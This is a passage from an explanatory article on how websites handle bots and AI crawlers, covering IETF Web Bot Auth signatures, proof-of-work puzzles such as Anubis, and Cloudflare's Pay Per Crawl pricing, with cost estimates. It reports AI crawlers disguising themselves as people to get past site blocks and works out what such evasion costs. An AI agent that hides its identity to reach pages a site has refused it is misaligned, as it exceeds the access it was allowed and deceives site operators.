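Some proposals let bots identify themselves so that sites don't have to guess. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a system called Web Bot Auth. A bot's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key, which the bot uses to sign its requests. The site then checks the signature with the public key. Because a valid signature requires the private key, it is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy.

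*HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft for the IETF's working group, defines a standard web address for publishing a bot's public key and a header that directs the site to that key. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft is not yet a standard and could change. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

A signature shows who sent a request but not whether the site should accept it, as the vendor TinyFish has noted. The site still needs a policy for each operator, and it may know nothing about a new one. But a signature reliably links an operator's requests, so the site can keep a record of the operator's behaviour and respond to bad conduct without guessing which sessions belong together.

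A bot trying to pass for a person won't sign its requests, which is the most obvious objection to relying on signatures. Signatures also can't show that a company did not send an unsigned request. In the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity, signatures could have confirmed which requests came from Perplexity's declared crawlers, but not who sent the disguised ones. Default blocks on declared agents, such as Cloudflare's on pages with ads, also discourage operators from signing.

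If a few large companies keep the lists of trusted operators, they could become new gatekeepers, and a student's crawler or a small archive may find it hard to get listed. An AI agent that works inside a customer's browser raises a further problem, because a signature from the agent's maker doesn't show that the customer authorised the visit.

### Making every visitor do some work

Proof of work makes every visitor's computer solve a puzzle, so the site doesn't have to identify its visitors. Many open-source projects adopted this defence against AI crawlers in 2025, often using a free program called Anubis.

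The puzzle stops crawlers that download pages without running their code. It is much less of an obstacle to bots that use a real browser, and one of these, OpenClaw, got past it. If each puzzle takes one second, a million pages require about 278 hours of processor time, which costs less than $6 at 2 cents an hour. For a million pages to cost the operator $2,500, as the identities did in the earlier example, each puzzle would have to take seven and a half minutes, which human visitors would not accept.

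Even $6 may be an overestimate, because sites usually let a visitor continue for some time after solving one puzzle. If a solution lasts a day, the operator with 347 identities needs less than six minutes of computation to collect a million pages. A person with an old phone may wait several times longer than the bot's server for each puzzle.

### Charging for access

A site can also charge bots for access. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced a trial of Pay Per Crawl, a system in which a site sets a price and a crawler either pays it or doesn't get the page. This gives an honest crawler an alternative to being blocked or disguising itself, and it compensates the site for traffic that brings no readers or advertising income.

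To charge bots for access, a site has to know who operates them. It also has to detect bots that pose as people, because any it misses will read the page for free. An operator that cares only about money will pay if the price is lower than the cost of evading detection, though some companies will pay more to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity. A flat price can exclude researchers and archives that collect many pages but earn nothing from them.

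In the earlier example, each identity costs 50 cents and is blocked after 200 pages, so evasion costs 0.25 cents a page. Paying the site is cheaper if it charges 0.2 cents a page. If it charges 1 cent, evasion is cheaper unless the detector improves enough to block each identity within 50 pages.
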